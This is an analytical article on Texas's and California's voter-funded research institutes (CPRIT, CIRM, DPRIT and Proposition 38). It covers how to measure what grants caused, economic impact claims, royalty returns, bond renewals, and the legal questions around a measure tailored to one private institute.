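CPRIT spends part of its research money recruiting scientists to Texas. Its best-known recruit is James Allison, who moved from Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York to MD Anderson in 2012. He shared the 2018 Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine for discovering a way to treat cancer by releasing the brakes on the immune system.

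James Allison did the work that won him a Nobel Prize before he moved to Houston. Dana Leach, Matthew Krummel and Allison published the central experiment in *Enhancement of Antitumor Immunity by CTLA-4 Blockade* (1996), when Allison was at the University of California, Berkeley. They blocked CTLA-4, a protein that restrains immune cells, which enabled mice to reject tumors. The first drug based on the idea, ipilimumab, won FDA approval in 2011. CPRIT can take credit for bringing him to Houston and some credit for his work there since, but not for the discovery.

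Recruitment can also benefit Texas without benefiting the country as a whole. A scientist who moves from New York to Houston brings Texas a laboratory that New York loses. Patients benefit only if the scientist does better work after the move, perhaps because of more money or better colleagues. CPRIT's tally of 351 recruits mainly shows that Texas could afford to hire them. To find out whether moving improved their work, an evaluator could compare them with similar scientists who turned down CPRIT's offers.

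Texas has gone from one comprehensive cancer center to three since CPRIT began. The National Cancer Institute gives this title to centers with the broadest research programs. CPRIT's money probably helped the two new ones qualify, though their universities and federal grants also supported them.

CPRIT has spent $434 million, about a tenth of its awards, on 332 prevention projects. It counts 11.8 million services, at about $37 each, but the number of people is lower because one person may receive several services. Prevention is easier to judge in one respect, because researchers have already tested many kinds of cancer screening in large trials. An evaluator can use the number and type of screenings to estimate the deaths avoided, without waiting decades for results. It is harder to find out how many of these people would have had the same test anyway. A project that offers free screening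 to uninsured patients in a rural county probably adds more screenings than one in a city with several clinics.

CPRIT funds cancer screening as well as research, which gives Texas a useful standard for judging its research grants. If the agency knew roughly what a screening program achieved per million dollars, it could ask whether research was likely to do better. The estimate for research would be very uncertain, and research can produce treatments that benefit people everywhere for generations. The comparison would still matter, because CPRIT could spend the same money on screening.

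### Finding out what a grant caused

CIRM's 2025 annual report and its portfolio audit cover only funded projects. Without a comparison to similar projects that CIRM rejected, they cannot show how many of the funded projects would have gone ahead anyway. Comparing all funded projects with all rejected ones would also be misleading, because the funded projects had better applications to begin with.

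A fairer method, which economists call a regression discontinuity design, compares applicants who narrowly won with those who narrowly lost. Two applications that score 86 and 84 out of 100 are probably about equally good, and reviewers might have reversed them on another day. If only applicants like the first receive money, later differences between the two groups are likely to be due to the grant.

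Brian Jacob and Lars Lefgren used it in *The Impact of Research Grant Funding on Scientific Productivity* (2011) to study scientists who applied for federal grants from the National Institutes of Health between 1980 and 2000. A grant of about $1.7 million led to only about one extra paper over the next five years, an increase of 7 percent. Many rejected applicants had probably found other funding.

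Grants to young companies may matter more. In *Financing Innovation* (2017), Sabrina Howell studied small companies that had applied for US Department of Energy grants and found that a first grant roughly doubled a company's chance of later raising venture capital. These companies worked on energy technology, so the finding may not apply to drug development, where costs are much higher.

These results suggest where the two institutes are most likely to have made a difference. A California scientist who wanted to derive new embryonic stem cell lines in 2007 could not get federal funding, so CIRM's early grants probably caused more research than an ordinary federal grant would have. A Texas cancer biologist who lost a CPRIT competition could still apply to the National Cancer Institute. CIRM's advantage should have shrunk after 2009, when the federal government lifted its funding limits. An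 evaluator could check this by comparing applicants who narrowly missed CIRM funding before and after that date.

Such a study of either institute would need:

1. the scores of all applications in a competition, including the rejected ones;
2. a group of applications close to the cutoff on either side;
3. a record of which ones received money, since boards sometimes overrule the scores and losers can apply again;
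4. the same outcomes for both groups, such as papers, trials and approvals, over at least five to ten years.

CIRM already publishes the scores of some applications that its reviewers did not recommend. Its June 2026 list for preclinical development (CIRM, 2026) includes an application for $9.5 million for a project on restoring vision in glaucoma. The 15 reviewers gave it scores from 70 to 83, with a median of 80. Another project, on type 1 diabetes, had a median of 75. An evaluator could follow both projects for a decade and see whether they received other funding.

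The main difficulty is the small number of awards. In fiscal year 2024, 142 companies sent CPRIT preliminary applications for product development grants. CPRIT fully reviewed 31 and funded 12, for a total of $75 million. If 20 percent of rejected projects eventually reach a clinical trial, and a grant raises this to 30 percent, a study would need about 290 projects in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, by the standard formula. At 12 awards a year, CPRIT would take 24 years to fund that many, even if every one were close to the cutoff. An evaluator would have to combine several grant programs, or replace the yes-or-no outcome of whether a trial began with a quantity, such as the number of papers or the amount of later funding.

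The method also estimates only the effect of grants near the cutoff. Grants to the best applicants might have a larger effect, or a smaller one if those applicants could most easily have found other money. The method would miss benefits that rejected applicants share. CIRM has spent more than $48 million on 11 laboratories that train researchers and provide equipment and stem cells, whether or not those researchers have their own CIRM grants. If a scientist who narrowly lost a grant used one of these laboratories, comparing that scientist with a grant winner would understate what CIRM had done for both.

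## Judging the economic results and the money returned to the state

Medical benefits can take decades to appear, so both institutes also report earlier results, such as jobs, tax revenue and private investment. Most published estimates are large, but they measure the activity around an institute's grants, and much of that activity might have happened without the institute. Royalties are easier to check because they are actual payments to the state.

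### How grant spending becomes jobs and tax revenue

Economists usually estimate these effects with an input-output model, which is a table of what each industry buys from every other industry. When a university spends a grant, part of the money goes to local staff and suppliers. They spend some of it in the state, the people they pay do the same, and each round is smaller than the last. In simplified form:

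output = G × s / (1 − m)

G is the grant, s is the share the university spends in the state, and m is the share of each dollar received that people and firms spend there again. The full model solves x = (I − A)^−1 f for all industries at once, where x is the resulting output, I is the identity matrix, A lists what each industry buys from the others per dollar of output, and f lists the first purchases from each industry. Multiplying output by the average jobs and taxes per dollar of output gives the job and tax figures.

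Suppose an institute awards $100 million, s is 0.8 and m is 0.5. Output is $80 million divided by 0.5, or $160 million. If each $200,000 of output supports one person's work for a year and yields $12,000 in state and local taxes, the grants support 800 job-years and $9.6 million in taxes.

The same arithmetic works for any other spending. The table uses invented but plausible values of s for two alternatives.

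| Use of $100 million | First spent in the state | Total output | Job-years | State and local taxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research grants | $80 million | $160 million | 800 | $9.6 million |
| Road building | $85 million | $170 million | 850 | $10.2 million |
| Left with taxpayers | $70 million | $140 million | 700 | $8.4 million |

A study of the grants alone would report their gross effect of 800 job-years. Their net effect is smaller, because they produce only 100 more job-years than leaving the money with taxpayers would, and 50 fewer than building roads would. The University of Southern California's Schaeffer Center, which produced the main study of CIRM, acknowledges that any public investment has such ripple effects. For example, a fact sheet from AACI, an association of cancer centers, cites an estimate that $1.9 billion in federal awards from the National Institutes of Health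 supported 30,553 jobs in Texas in fiscal year 2024.

When the state funds grants with bonds, taxpayers give up nothing in the year of the grant, but debt service later leaves the state less to spend on other things that also support jobs.

The model also assumes that workers and supplies are available. That assumption was reasonable for the laboratories CIRM helped build from 2008, when construction workers were losing their jobs. When unemployment is low, a new laboratory hires many of its staff away from other employers.

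### The California and Texas studies

CIRM paid for the California study, *Economic Impacts of the California Institute for Regenerative Medicine (CIRM)* (Wei and Rose, 2019). The study and a companion report on health benefits together cost $206,000, and the study came out as CIRM was running out of money for new awards, according to California Stem Cell Report (2019).

The Perryman Group, a consulting firm in Waco, has produced similar estimates for CPRIT for many years. CPRIT publishes them, although the introduction to the 2024 study, *An Economic Assessment of the Cost of Cancer in Texas*, names no sponsor. Both studies used input-output models.

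| | CIRM: Wei and Rose | CPRIT: The Perryman Group |
|---|---|---|
| Period | Grants paid or due from 2006 to 2023 | Fiscal year 2024 |
| Narrow estimate | $5.0 billion of output, 27,208 job-years, $294 million in state and local taxes | $672 million of output, 7,638 jobs, $53 million in state and local taxes |
| Broad estimate | $10.7 billion of output, 56,549 job-years, $641 million in state and local taxes | $27.1 billion of output, 224,575 jobs, $2.1 billion in state and local taxes |
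| What the broad estimate adds | Recipients' own contributions, outside investment and CIRM's running costs | Long-term returns from research and cancer screening |

The California job figures are easy to misread because Wei and Rose defined a job as one person working full time for one year. Their 56,549 jobs over 18 years therefore average about 3,100 at a time. CIRM's *New Report Says Stem Cell Agency Produces Measurable Economic Benefits for California* (2019) nevertheless announced "tens of thousands of new jobs". Output is also a generous measure because it counts some dollars twice, once when a supplier sells a chemical and again in the price of the laboratory service that uses it. Without the double counting, the grants added $3.15 billion rather than $5.0 billion.

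Wei and Rose did not subtract debt service from their totals, or what the money would have produced elsewhere. If debt service is about $200 million a year, as officially estimated in 2004, even the broad estimate of tax revenue would cover only about three years of payments. According to *Critics Unmoved by Economic Report; Still Say No More Billions* (Jensen, 2019), the study changed few minds among CIRM's opponents, some of whom still called the agency a boondoggle.

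A bigger problem with the Texas study is that about 96 percent of the output in its broad estimate comes from assumed long-term returns to research. Some allowance for these returns is reasonable, because research creates value beyond the money spent on it, but this one is very hard to believe. By the study's own figures, $27.1 billion is about 1 percent of everything Texas produces, while CPRIT awards roughly $300 million a year.

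The Perryman Group estimates that CPRIT has generated $22.6 billion in state taxes since it began, or $22.1 billion after allowing for other typical uses of the money. The adjustment is only about 2 percent, probably because the firm did not count comparable long-term returns from those other uses, although schools and roads also produce them.

CPRIT mixes the two estimates in its publicity. Its May 2026 summary lists 8,144 permanent jobs and $2.57 billion in annual state and local taxes, or about $316,000 a year in taxes per job. The jobs figure is close to the narrow estimate for 2024, but the tax figure is too large to come from those jobs alone and must include the long-term returns.

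There is little independent research on such programs. *Sub-national technology policy and commerce*, an evaluation of CIRM in The Journal of Technology Transfer, noted that few studies had examined the economic impact of state science programs.

### Matching funds and outside investment

CPRIT also reports that its grantees have raised $12.45 billion from sources other than the state, compared with $3.72 billion in CPRIT contracts. For California, Wei and Rose counted about $1 billion that recipients contributed to their own projects, $1.64 billion in private investment and $318 million in later grants. This money is an effect of an institute only if it would not have come anyway. Its effect on the state's economy also depends on whether someone would otherwise have spent it in the state on something else.

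Buildings provide some of the best evidence. CIRM gave the University of Southern California $27 million for a stem cell center, and the Eli and Edythe Broad Foundation added $30 million. USC Stem Cell says the building would never have existed without CIRM's money. That is plausible, since a donor is more likely to pay for half a building when someone else has promised the other half. The foundation's gift clearly helped stem cell research, but it helped California's economy only if the foundation would otherwise have kept the money or spent it in another state.

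Matching funds in Texas are weaker evidence of new investment. Universities can count some of their unpaid overhead toward the match, and the University of Texas System's *Research Funding Report* notes that some of its institutions matched CPRIT's grants from internal sources. Money already in a university's budget is not new investment, but the Perryman Group included matching funds in its estimates.

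Federal grants that follow a recruited scientist to Texas bring new money into the state, but CPRIT adds only the amount beyond what someone else the university would have hired would have won. If a recruit wins $1 million a year in federal grants and that other person would have won $600,000, CPRIT's contribution is $400,000 a year.

Private investment is the hardest result to attribute to the grants, because CPRIT and investors both look for promising companies and will often choose the same ones. Sabrina Howell's study of energy companies suggests that grants can still help companies raise money, since a first federal grant doubled their chance of raising venture capital. If the same were true of CPRIT, about half of the $8.14 billion its companies have raised would be due to the grants, but drug companies may respond quite differently.

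Investment totals can also include money that does little for the research an institute funded. Wei and Rose's table of private investment lists $511 million, almost a third of the total, under the immune disorder ADA-SCID. Orchard Therapeutics had licensed the gene therapy for this disorder, and much of the $511 million came from selling shares in Orchard, a British company that had several other products and stopped investing in this therapy in 2020.

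### What successful recipients owe

The states' rules for sharing revenue differ in both the amount due and what the state can do with it.

| Rules | What the state collects | Where the money goes |
|---|---|---|
| CIRM, earlier grants | 25% of licensing revenue above $500,000 | General revenue until 2020, patients' costs since then |
| CIRM, grants since September 2018 | Nothing before sales begin, then a royalty on sales | Patients' costs |
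| CPRIT | Terms negotiated in each contract | Debt service on CPRIT's bonds |
| Proposition 38 | 10% of revenue from funded research | General revenue until it covers the bonds and interest, then research |

CIRM's *Revenue Sharing* (2012) gives the state's share of what a university earned by licensing a discovery as 25 percent. The state could therefore collect years before a drug went on sale. For newer grants, CIRM (2025) sets a royalty of 0.1 percent of sales for each $1 million awarded. Payments stop after ten years, or sooner if they reach nine times the award. The contract terms add a 1 percent royalty in some cases.

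Under the basic royalty, a $10 million award entitles the state to 1 percent of sales. The product would have to sell an average of $100 million a year for the state to get its $10 million back over the ten years, without interest. For the state to collect the maximum of $90 million, sales would have to average $900 million a year. Both sales thresholds are the same for an award of any size, because the royalty rate rises in proportion to the award.

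According to California Stem Cell Report, companies can also end their duty to pay royalties by converting a CIRM grant into a loan and repaying it with interest. CIRM then receives an earlier and more certain payment but gives up part of the gain from a very successful product.

The Texas Health and Safety Code's *Establishment of Fund* (2013) reserves CPRIT's royalties for debt service. Under the law, CPRIT must also balance the state's share against the need to keep researchers motivated. Citizen Portal, a website that summarizes public meetings, reported that CPRIT starts negotiations with companies from a capped royalty, with 0.5 percent of sales after the cap, and that it has sometimes taken shares instead. California cannot take shares because its constitution bars the state from owning stock. The ban dates from the late 1800s, when railroad companies strongly influenced the state's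 politics.

### The royalties promised and received

During the 2004 campaign, supporters of Proposition 71 commissioned a study that predicted royalties of up to $1.1 billion. California received its first royalty payment in February 2018, more than 13 years after the vote. City of Hope, which had licensed work on brain tumors that CIRM began funding in 2012, paid almost $200,000, according to California Stem Cell Report's *After 13 years, California Receives Its First Stem Cell Royalty Check* (2018).

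By January 2022 the total was only $557,292. Then Stanford paid $15.6 million from its earnings on the sale of Forty Seven, the company developing magrolimab, as Capitol Weekly's *State stem cell agency's first royalties* reported. CIRM received another $125,000 in the 2022–23 fiscal year and nothing in 2023–24, according to CIRM's *Independent Auditor's Reports, Management's Discussion and Analysis, Basic Financial Statements* (2026).

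These payments total about $16 million, which is 1.5 percent of the highest prediction in 2004 and about 0.3 percent of the $4.6 billion CIRM had awarded by mid-2025. A comparable total for Texas is hard to find, but CPRIT's royalties would have to be very large to cover much of its debt service.

About 96 percent of California's receipts came from the sale of Forty Seven to Gilead. CIRM had supported Forty Seven's work with $15 million directly and $30 million indirectly, so the state got back roughly a third of that money. Under CIRM's current rules, it would have received nothing, because Gilead abandoned Forty Seven's drug, magrolimab, before selling any. The current rules make it easier for a university or company to develop a treatment, but the state must wait for payment until the treatment succeeds.

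Jeff Sheehy, then on CIRM's board, argued that the state should be able to own shares in the companies it helps. Forty Seven, one of those companies, seems to support his case. Its shares fell to $5.53 in October 2019, and Gilead bought them for $95.50 each a few months later, according to Capitol Weekly. But most such companies fail, and a state with a portfolio of their shares would also have held shares in the ones that failed.

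Royalties arrive late because a discovery normally needs years of development before anyone will pay for it. They are small partly because most projects never reach the market, and partly because almost two-thirds of CIRM's grants through 2018 paid for buildings, training and early laboratory research. CIRM told California Stem Cell Report that it had never expected revenue sharing to repay the $3 billion, which is not what voters heard in 2004. The policy is sensible, because very few companies would have accepted CIRM's money if it had demanded a high enough return to repay that sum.

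Preserving the right to royalties may have cost California more than the royalties have brought in. A state that wants royalties may have to sell taxable bonds, which carry higher interest. As of 2016, California had not used any tax-exempt bonds for CIRM, according to California Stem Cell Report (2016). The extra cost depends on later interest rates, and grants to companies might have required some taxable bonds anyway. But even 0.1 percentage points more interest on $3 billion would cost about $3 million a year at first. Over the life of the bonds, the total would exceed the royalties received so far.

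The state can no longer use these royalties to repay the bonds. Proposition 14 reserved them for helping California patients who cannot afford treatments that CIRM helped develop, and this help can cover the costs of taking part in research. The royalty fund held $16.8 million, including interest, in June 2024. CIRM had permission to spend $2 million of it on patient assistance that year but had not yet begun to do so.

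### Whether Proposition 38 can repay its bonds

Proposition 38 again gives the state a share of the revenue from funded research, but a smaller one than CIRM's older rules did. Suppose a company sells $500 million a year of a drug that came from the research and pays the university that discovered it 4 percent, or $20 million. The state would receive a tenth of that payment, or $2 million. Debt service will be $500 million to $600 million a year, so covering it would take 250 to 300 such drugs on the market at once.

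On the same terms, even a drug with sales of $20 billion a year, a level very few have reached, would bring the state only $80 million a year, or about 15 percent of the debt service. A sale like Forty Seven's, which earned Stanford $67 million, would bring the state $6.7 million, enough to cover about four days of debt service.

CIRM's record also suggests that royalties would repay little of the cost of the bonds. If Proposition 38's $8.4 billion produced royalties at the rate CIRM's awards have so far, the state would receive about $30 million. That estimate is probably too low, because CIRM's newer grants have had little time to produce anything, but even ten times as much would cover only about 3 percent of the bonds' cost.

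The Legislative Analyst's Office, which was more open to the possibility of significant revenue, also noted that new treatments could raise or lower what the state spends on patients' care. That change in spending might affect the budget more than royalties would. Any repayment could also take decades, a concern Robert Kaplan raised with CBS News. At 3 percent interest, a dollar received in 25 years is worth 48 cents today.

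## Going back to the voters: renewals, copies and rejections

Royalties will not keep CIRM or CPRIT going, so once either institute has spent the sum its voters authorized, it has to win another statewide vote or close. The founders avoided the yearly budget process by asking for about ten years of money at once, which replaced many small funding decisions with a very large one each decade.

### What happens as the money runs out

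The end of bond funding causes trouble for scientists well before an institute spends its last dollar. Suppose an institute awards $300 million a year for ten years and pays out each grant over four. Laboratories would still receive money in year 13, but a scientist whose grant ended in year 11 could not apply to the institute for another. A researcher deciding at the end of year 8 whether to move to the state could count on only two more rounds of awards.

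CIRM's original bonds stopped funding new projects the year before voters renewed its funding. By then, CIRM had commissioned outside reviews of its work and its economic effects, partly to help make its case to voters.

The Texas legislature put CPRIT's renewal on the November 2019 ballot while the institute was still making new awards, so its grantees never faced the gap that CIRM's did.

A vote after 12 or 16 years is also badly timed for judging medical research. In 2020 magrolimab looked like CIRM's greatest success, and it failed in larger trials only after the vote. Kresladi, the first approved therapy that CIRM counts as its own, was approved more than five years after the vote, too late to help CIRM's case. Texans voted a year after James Allison won the Nobel Prize and in the same year that Merck bought Peloton. Voters in both states were judging impressive news, much of which was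 little evidence of what the grants had caused.

California votes on initiatives only at November general elections, so CIRM can return to voters in 2028 or 2030, before its bond money runs out in about 2031. If it waits until 2030 and loses, it can't try again before then. Texas usually votes on constitutional amendments in November of odd years, so CPRIT could return in 2029 or 2031. But its legal authority expires in September 2029 unless legislators extend it, so they will probably consider the extension and a new bond amendment together.

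### The renewals of 2019 and 2020

| | CPRIT, November 2019 | CIRM, November 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Who put it on the ballot | The Texas Legislature | Robert Klein's campaign, by initiative |
| New borrowing | $3 billion | $5.5 billion |
| Kind of election | Odd year, low turnout | Presidential year, almost 17 million votes on the measure |
| Share voting yes | 64.0% | 51.09% |
| Change from the founding vote | Up 2.6 points | Down 8 points |

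In Texas, supporters pointed to the scientists and companies CPRIT had attracted and said that cancer affects most families. Opponents said that funding cancer research was not the state's job, and they could also cite the 2012 scandal. The scandal doesn't seem to have done lasting damage. By 2019 the state had replaced the board and rewritten the rules, and six years had passed without a similar failure.

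Klein had to gather more than 600,000 signatures in California before his campaign could begin. It raised $19.73 million, including $8.08 million from Klein, according to Ballotpedia. He again promised treatments, this time with $1.5 billion reserved for diseases of the brain and nervous system. Opponents replied that the federal government now funded stem cell research, that CIRM's board still had conflicts of interest, and that the state should not take on more debt during a pandemic. Several large newspapers recommended a no vote.

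The measure would have failed if about 183,000 people, roughly 1 in 90 of those who voted on it, had switched sides.

### Why California's margin was so thin

One explanation is that CIRM had lost its original purpose. In 2004, Californians could vote against President Bush's limits on embryonic stem cell research by voting for Proposition 71. President Obama lifted those limits in 2009, and by 2020 most voters had no federal policy to protest. Proposition 38 fits this account, because it passed after the Trump administration had cut research grants, and its 54.2 percent in the provisional count falls between the 2004 and 2020 results. But three elections with different measures and electorates can't establish a pattern.

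The pandemic is the other obvious possible explanation, but voters had probably become wary of borrowing before the state's deficit appeared. On March 3, 2020, before California's first lockdown, they rejected a $15 billion bond for school buildings, with about 47 percent in favor, even though school bonds are usually among the easiest to pass. The governor projected a $54 billion budget shortfall that May.

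CIRM may also have lost votes because of its record. It had no approved product of its own and had collected very little in royalties. The Texas case weakens this explanation somewhat, because CPRIT gained support despite a worse scandal.

The comparison with Texas overstates CPRIT's relative popularity, though. Texans approved nine of the ten amendments on their 2019 ballot, while Californians approved five of the 12 measures on theirs in November 2020. A Texas amendment needs a two-thirds vote in each legislative chamber before it reaches voters, which removes most of the contentious ones. Proposition 14 did better than most California measures that year, while CPRIT's 64 percent was a fairly ordinary result for Texas.

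### DPRIT: a copy paid for in cash

Lieutenant Governor Dan Patrick, who presided over the Texas Senate, made the dementia institute one of his priorities for 2025. The state had a projected surplus of almost $24 billion, so it could fund the institute with an eighth of that instead of borrowing. The amendment passed the Senate 31 to 0 and the House 123 to 21. Every Democrat who voted and about 80 percent of Republicans supported it, according to Ballotpedia's *Texas Proposition 14, Establish Dementia Prevention and Research Institute of Texas Amendment*.

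DPRIT's drafters copied CPRIT closely. The governor, the lieutenant governor and the House speaker each appoint three members of its nine-member board, which sets priorities for grants. Recipients must have money of their own equal to half of each grant. The legislature may release up to $300 million a year from the fund but need not release any, so DPRIT will have to ask for its money in each budget, as CPRIT does. DPRIT's statute expires on September 1, 2035.

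The text also sends the fund's interest to the state's general revenue, so the $3 billion will not grow. At $300 million a year, it would last ten years, and with 3 percent inflation the tenth year's grants would buy about as much as $230 million does in the first. The fund costs the rest of the budget less than it appears to, because the state keeps earning interest on the money set aside.

Ballotpedia found no committee registered to campaign for or against the measure. The Alzheimer's Association, AARP and at least six newspapers endorsed it, as did several hospitals that could apply for grants, including Houston Methodist and Texas Children's. Three of the newspapers cited CPRIT as a success. Texas Policy Research, which opposed the measure, called CPRIT a failure that lawmakers were repeating. Representative Brian Harrison called the plan "corporate welfare on steroids".

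Voters approved it by 2,016,281 to 924,001, a larger share than either CPRIT measure received, with no organized campaign behind it. Texans also approved all 16 of the other amendments on that ballot. A lawsuit has since kept the institute from opening. A long delay could jeopardize the $3 billion transfer, because the clause that orders it expires on January 1, 2029.

### Proposition 38 and the institute it describes

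Proposition 38 gives half of its $8.4 billion to a single, unnamed nonprofit institute. The California Secretary of State's *Text of Proposed Laws* lists the criteria the institute must meet. A CalMatters investigation, reprinted in Piedmont Exedra as *Is this proposition a $4 billion giveaway*, compared these criteria with the California Institute for Immunology and Immunotherapy, a nonprofit in Los Angeles. Gary Michelson, who wrote the measure, co-founded that institute, chairs its board and has given it at least $120 million.

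| What the measure requires | What the Los Angeles institute has |
|---|---|
| A nonprofit that existed by January 1, 2025, and whose founders created it mainly for immunology research | Nonprofit since 2022, with that purpose |
| An agreement by the same date with a University of California campus whose health system has more than 35,000 inpatient admissions and 3.5 million outpatient visits a year | An agreement with UCLA, which had 4.1 million outpatient visits in 2025. UC San Francisco was next, with 3.4 million |
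| Senior campus officials on its board | Four UCLA administrators |
| A site of at least 200,000 square feet by January 1, 2026 | Between 360,000 and 500,000 square feet planned on UCLA property |
| At least $250 million in gifts or pledges | A reported $250 million |
| At least $50 million each for a rapid vaccine program and a microbiome program | $50 million gifts from Michelson and his wife for programs with almost the same descriptions |

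A state giving an institute $4.2 billion could reasonably require a large building, a hospital for clinical trials and other donors. But the outpatient threshold falls between UCLA and the next largest campus, and it is odd to require every immunology institute to have both a vaccine program and a microbiome program. The January 2025 deadlines had also passed before Michelson submitted the measure, so nobody could read it and then set up a competitor that qualified.

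A UCLA spokesman confirmed that no other nonprofit affiliated with the university could qualify. Sarah Hill, a political scientist at California State University, Fullerton, called the wording "oddly specific with numbers". Claudia Briggs, the campaign's spokeswoman, denied that the campaign had tailored the measure to one institute. She said the criteria would make sure the recipient could start work at once and already had money, space and a close university partner. She did not name another institute that met them.

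The state health department has 90 days from the measure's effective date to choose an institute and sign an agreement. It can relax the criteria only if no institute both meets them and is willing to sign, and then only as far as necessary. The department reviews the agreement every five years. It can end the agreement only if it finds that the institute's failures seriously frustrate the measure's purposes, and only after giving the institute a chance to correct those failures.

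These terms protect the institute's work from a hostile governor, a protection CIRM's founders also wanted. They also remove the comparison between proposals, the step at which CPRIT's system failed in 2012, because the department chooses only once and probably has only one option.

### The half open to competition

The other $4.2 billion goes to competitive grants, but scientists can apply only if their institution has a representative on the council that awards the money.

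Seven University of California campuses each appoint one member. Those seven choose 10 to 15 more from other nonprofit universities and institutes, so between 17 and 22 institutions can win grants. The campuses at Merced, Santa Barbara and Santa Cruz have no seat. Critics of CIRM complained that most of its money went to institutions with links to its board, and Proposition 38 requires all of this half of its own funding to go to such institutions.

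The council may set up peer review panels but does not have to. It writes its own rules on conflicts of interest, guided by those of the National Academy of Sciences. Every member must have experience in immunology, so the council will have more expertise than CIRM's board did but fewer members from outside the field to question its decisions.

If the department selects Michelson's institute, the institute will also have a role in this half. The council must confer with it before making final decisions. Each grantee must offer the institute a substantial role in the research, and must offer UCLA a substantial role in any clinical trial. If the institute accepts, it leads the negotiations to license the results to companies. It also reviews every other licensing deal before the parties sign, according to the National Law Review's *California's $8.4 Billion Immunology Bet*.

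Michelson told the American Association of Immunologists that he wanted the state's research centers to work as "an integrated innovation network". A shared licensing office could help small universities that rarely negotiate with drug companies. This arrangement also means laboratories will compete for grants while a rival for the same scientists and discoveries advises the judges.

The licensing terms are stricter than the campaign suggested when it promised a 10 percent return. A company must normally pay the grantee at least 10 percent of its gross revenue from a discovery, and the grantee passes a tenth of that to the state. The health department can approve a lower royalty, but never below 5 percent. At the standard rate the state receives 1 percent of a product's sales, so it would need $50 billion to $60 billion of sales a year to cover the debt service. The state receives nothing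 if a company decides 10 percent is too much and licenses something else.

### Whether a ballot measure may pick a private institute

California's constitution bars a measure from going to the voters or taking effect if it "names or identifies any private corporation" and assigns that corporation a task, power or duty (Counsel Stack, *California Constitution Article II, § 12*).

Proposition 38 names nobody, so the argument is about the word "identifies". A plaintiff could argue that a description only one organization can meet identifies it as much as a name would. In 1989 the California Supreme Court applied the rule to an organization that had no existing name, when it struck out part of an insurance initiative that called for a new nonprofit corporation to represent consumers.

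The state could argue that a public department makes the selection, that the department can change the criteria if they fail, and that an institute receiving a research grant is not obviously performing a function of government. The last argument is weaker because the measure provides more than money. It also gives the chosen institute a say in other people's grants and a standing role in their licensing deals, which look much more like powers and duties.

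In *County of Alameda v. Alameda County Taxpayers' Assn., Inc* (Cetient), the court framed the test as whether a measure gives a specific named or identified corporation a function, power or duty that amounts to a special privilege. The county won that case. Even a successful challenge might not invalidate all of Proposition 38. In *Pala Band of Mission Indians v. Board of Supervisors* (1997, Justia), an appeals court found that one section of a San Diego County initiative broke the rule by naming a private company, but held that the section could be separated from the rest.

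CIRM never faced this problem, because Proposition 71 created a public agency. A sponsor who wants to fund an existing private institute has to describe the recipient specifically enough to ensure that the institute gets the money, without being so specific that a court would strike down the measure.

### The campaign and the first weeks

Michelson needed about 550,000 signatures to put the measure on the ballot. By July 2026, he and a nonprofit he founded had given at least $8.2 million, and Meyer Luskin, another co-founder of the institute, had given at least $5 million. By the election, Michelson's total had reached $45 million, about 1 percent of what the institute stands to receive, though the institute is a nonprofit and the money would not be his.

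The sum did not stand out in 2026. Donors gave more than $837 million to campaigns over the 14 measures on the November ballot, most of it in a fight over a tax on billionaires, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ballot measure spending tops $1 billion in California November election* (2026). A research bond that would have been a major story in a quieter year competed with that fight for attention.

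The ballot summary said that half the money would go to a single institute but did not name it. Robert Kaplan did not raise the point in his official argument against the measure. He objected to borrowing for research and to choosing scientific fields by election, and described the recipient only as a new University of California institute. CBS News reported that the No campaign later took up CalMatters' findings. Voters who relied on the printed guide would not have seen what became the main objection.

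The measure's supporters were better known than its opponents. They included the Alzheimer's Association, the Michael J. Fox Foundation and AAI, which had never before endorsed a state ballot initiative. The Associated Press called the result on November 9, when the yes side led by 54 percent to 46.

Two weeks later, CalMatters reporter Zinshteyn reported that the institute likely to receive the money had no chief executive (*The institute likely to get $4 billion from Prop. 38*, 2026). In September it had three employees, though it had planned to have 51 by then (CalMatters, *This institute could get $4 billion from a ballot measure*, 2026). Its future home, the UCLA Research Park, is still under construction and is expected to be fully occupied in 2035, according to the Daily Bruin.

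That is hard to reconcile with the campaign's claim that the criteria would select an institute ready to begin at once. A new organization could still start quickly, because the measure lets the institute direct research at other laboratories instead of doing it all in its own building. The state can also lend it $100 million before the first bond sale, compared with the $3 million that Proposition 71 provided for CIRM. But the institute would then be making very large decisions about other laboratories' work before it had many staff.

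A California initiative takes effect five days after the secretary of state certifies the vote. If that happens on the December 11 deadline, the health department will have until mid-March 2027 to sign.

### Senate Bill 895: from $23 billion to $7.5 billion

In his official argument, Kaplan recommended Senator Scott Wiener's plan as an alternative to Proposition 38. The plan was for a state research agency that could fund any field. Kaplan didn't mention that Wiener also meant to pay for it with bonds, which Kaplan had just called an inappropriate way to finance research.

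The University of California and the United Auto Workers, the union that represents its graduate student researchers, sponsored the bill together. They are often opponents, but both had a lot to lose from federal cuts. The university received around $3 billion in federal research grants in 2024–25, about half of its research spending. Senator Wiener first proposed a $23 billion bond and had cut it to $12 billion by May 2026, when the Senate passed the bill 29 to 9, according to his office's *Senate Passes Science Bond by Senator Wiener*.

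The bill then stalled in the Assembly, whose leaders wanted a housing bond on the November ballot and feared that a second large bond would cause the housing bond to fail. Zinshteyn reported that Wiener later confirmed this. The bill missed the June deadline, and legislators cut it to $5 billion. Its supporters kept working through the summer and agreed with legislative leaders and the governor to set the bond at $7.5 billion and move the vote to March 2028.

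Voters approved both the housing bond and Proposition 38 in November 2026, but that doesn't prove they would also have approved a third bond, for $12 billion.

The final bill sets aside $1 billion for science buildings at the state's two public university systems. Most of the rest can go to fields including biomedicine, wildfire prevention and water supply, and both universities and companies can apply. Spread over ten years, the $7.5 billion would provide $750 million a year, a quarter of what the University of California alone receives annually from the federal government. Wiener's supporters call the bond a backstop, but at that size it could replace only a small part of a large cut in federal funding.

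Under the bill, council members must withdraw from decisions in which they have a financial interest, but may vote on research into a disease that they or their relatives have, according to CalMatters' *SB 895* (2026). This matches CIRM's position in an old dispute with the Institute of Medicine, which wanted conflict rules to cover such personal interests too.

A March vote may be difficult to win. Turnout is lower in a primary than in November, and California's last two statewide bonds in presidential primaries did poorly. A school bond lost in 2020, and a $6.4 billion mental health bond passed in March 2024 with just over 50 percent of the vote. Wiener's coalition will also have no single disease to campaign on and, so far, no donor like Michelson to pay for advertising.

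### New Jersey and Ohio

On November 6, 2007, the day Texans created CPRIT, New Jersey voters rejected a $450 million bond for stem cell research by about 53 percent to 47. Governor Jon Corzine had backed it, and the legislature had put it on the ballot. The bond would have come to about $52 per resident, compared with about $126 for the Texas bonds.

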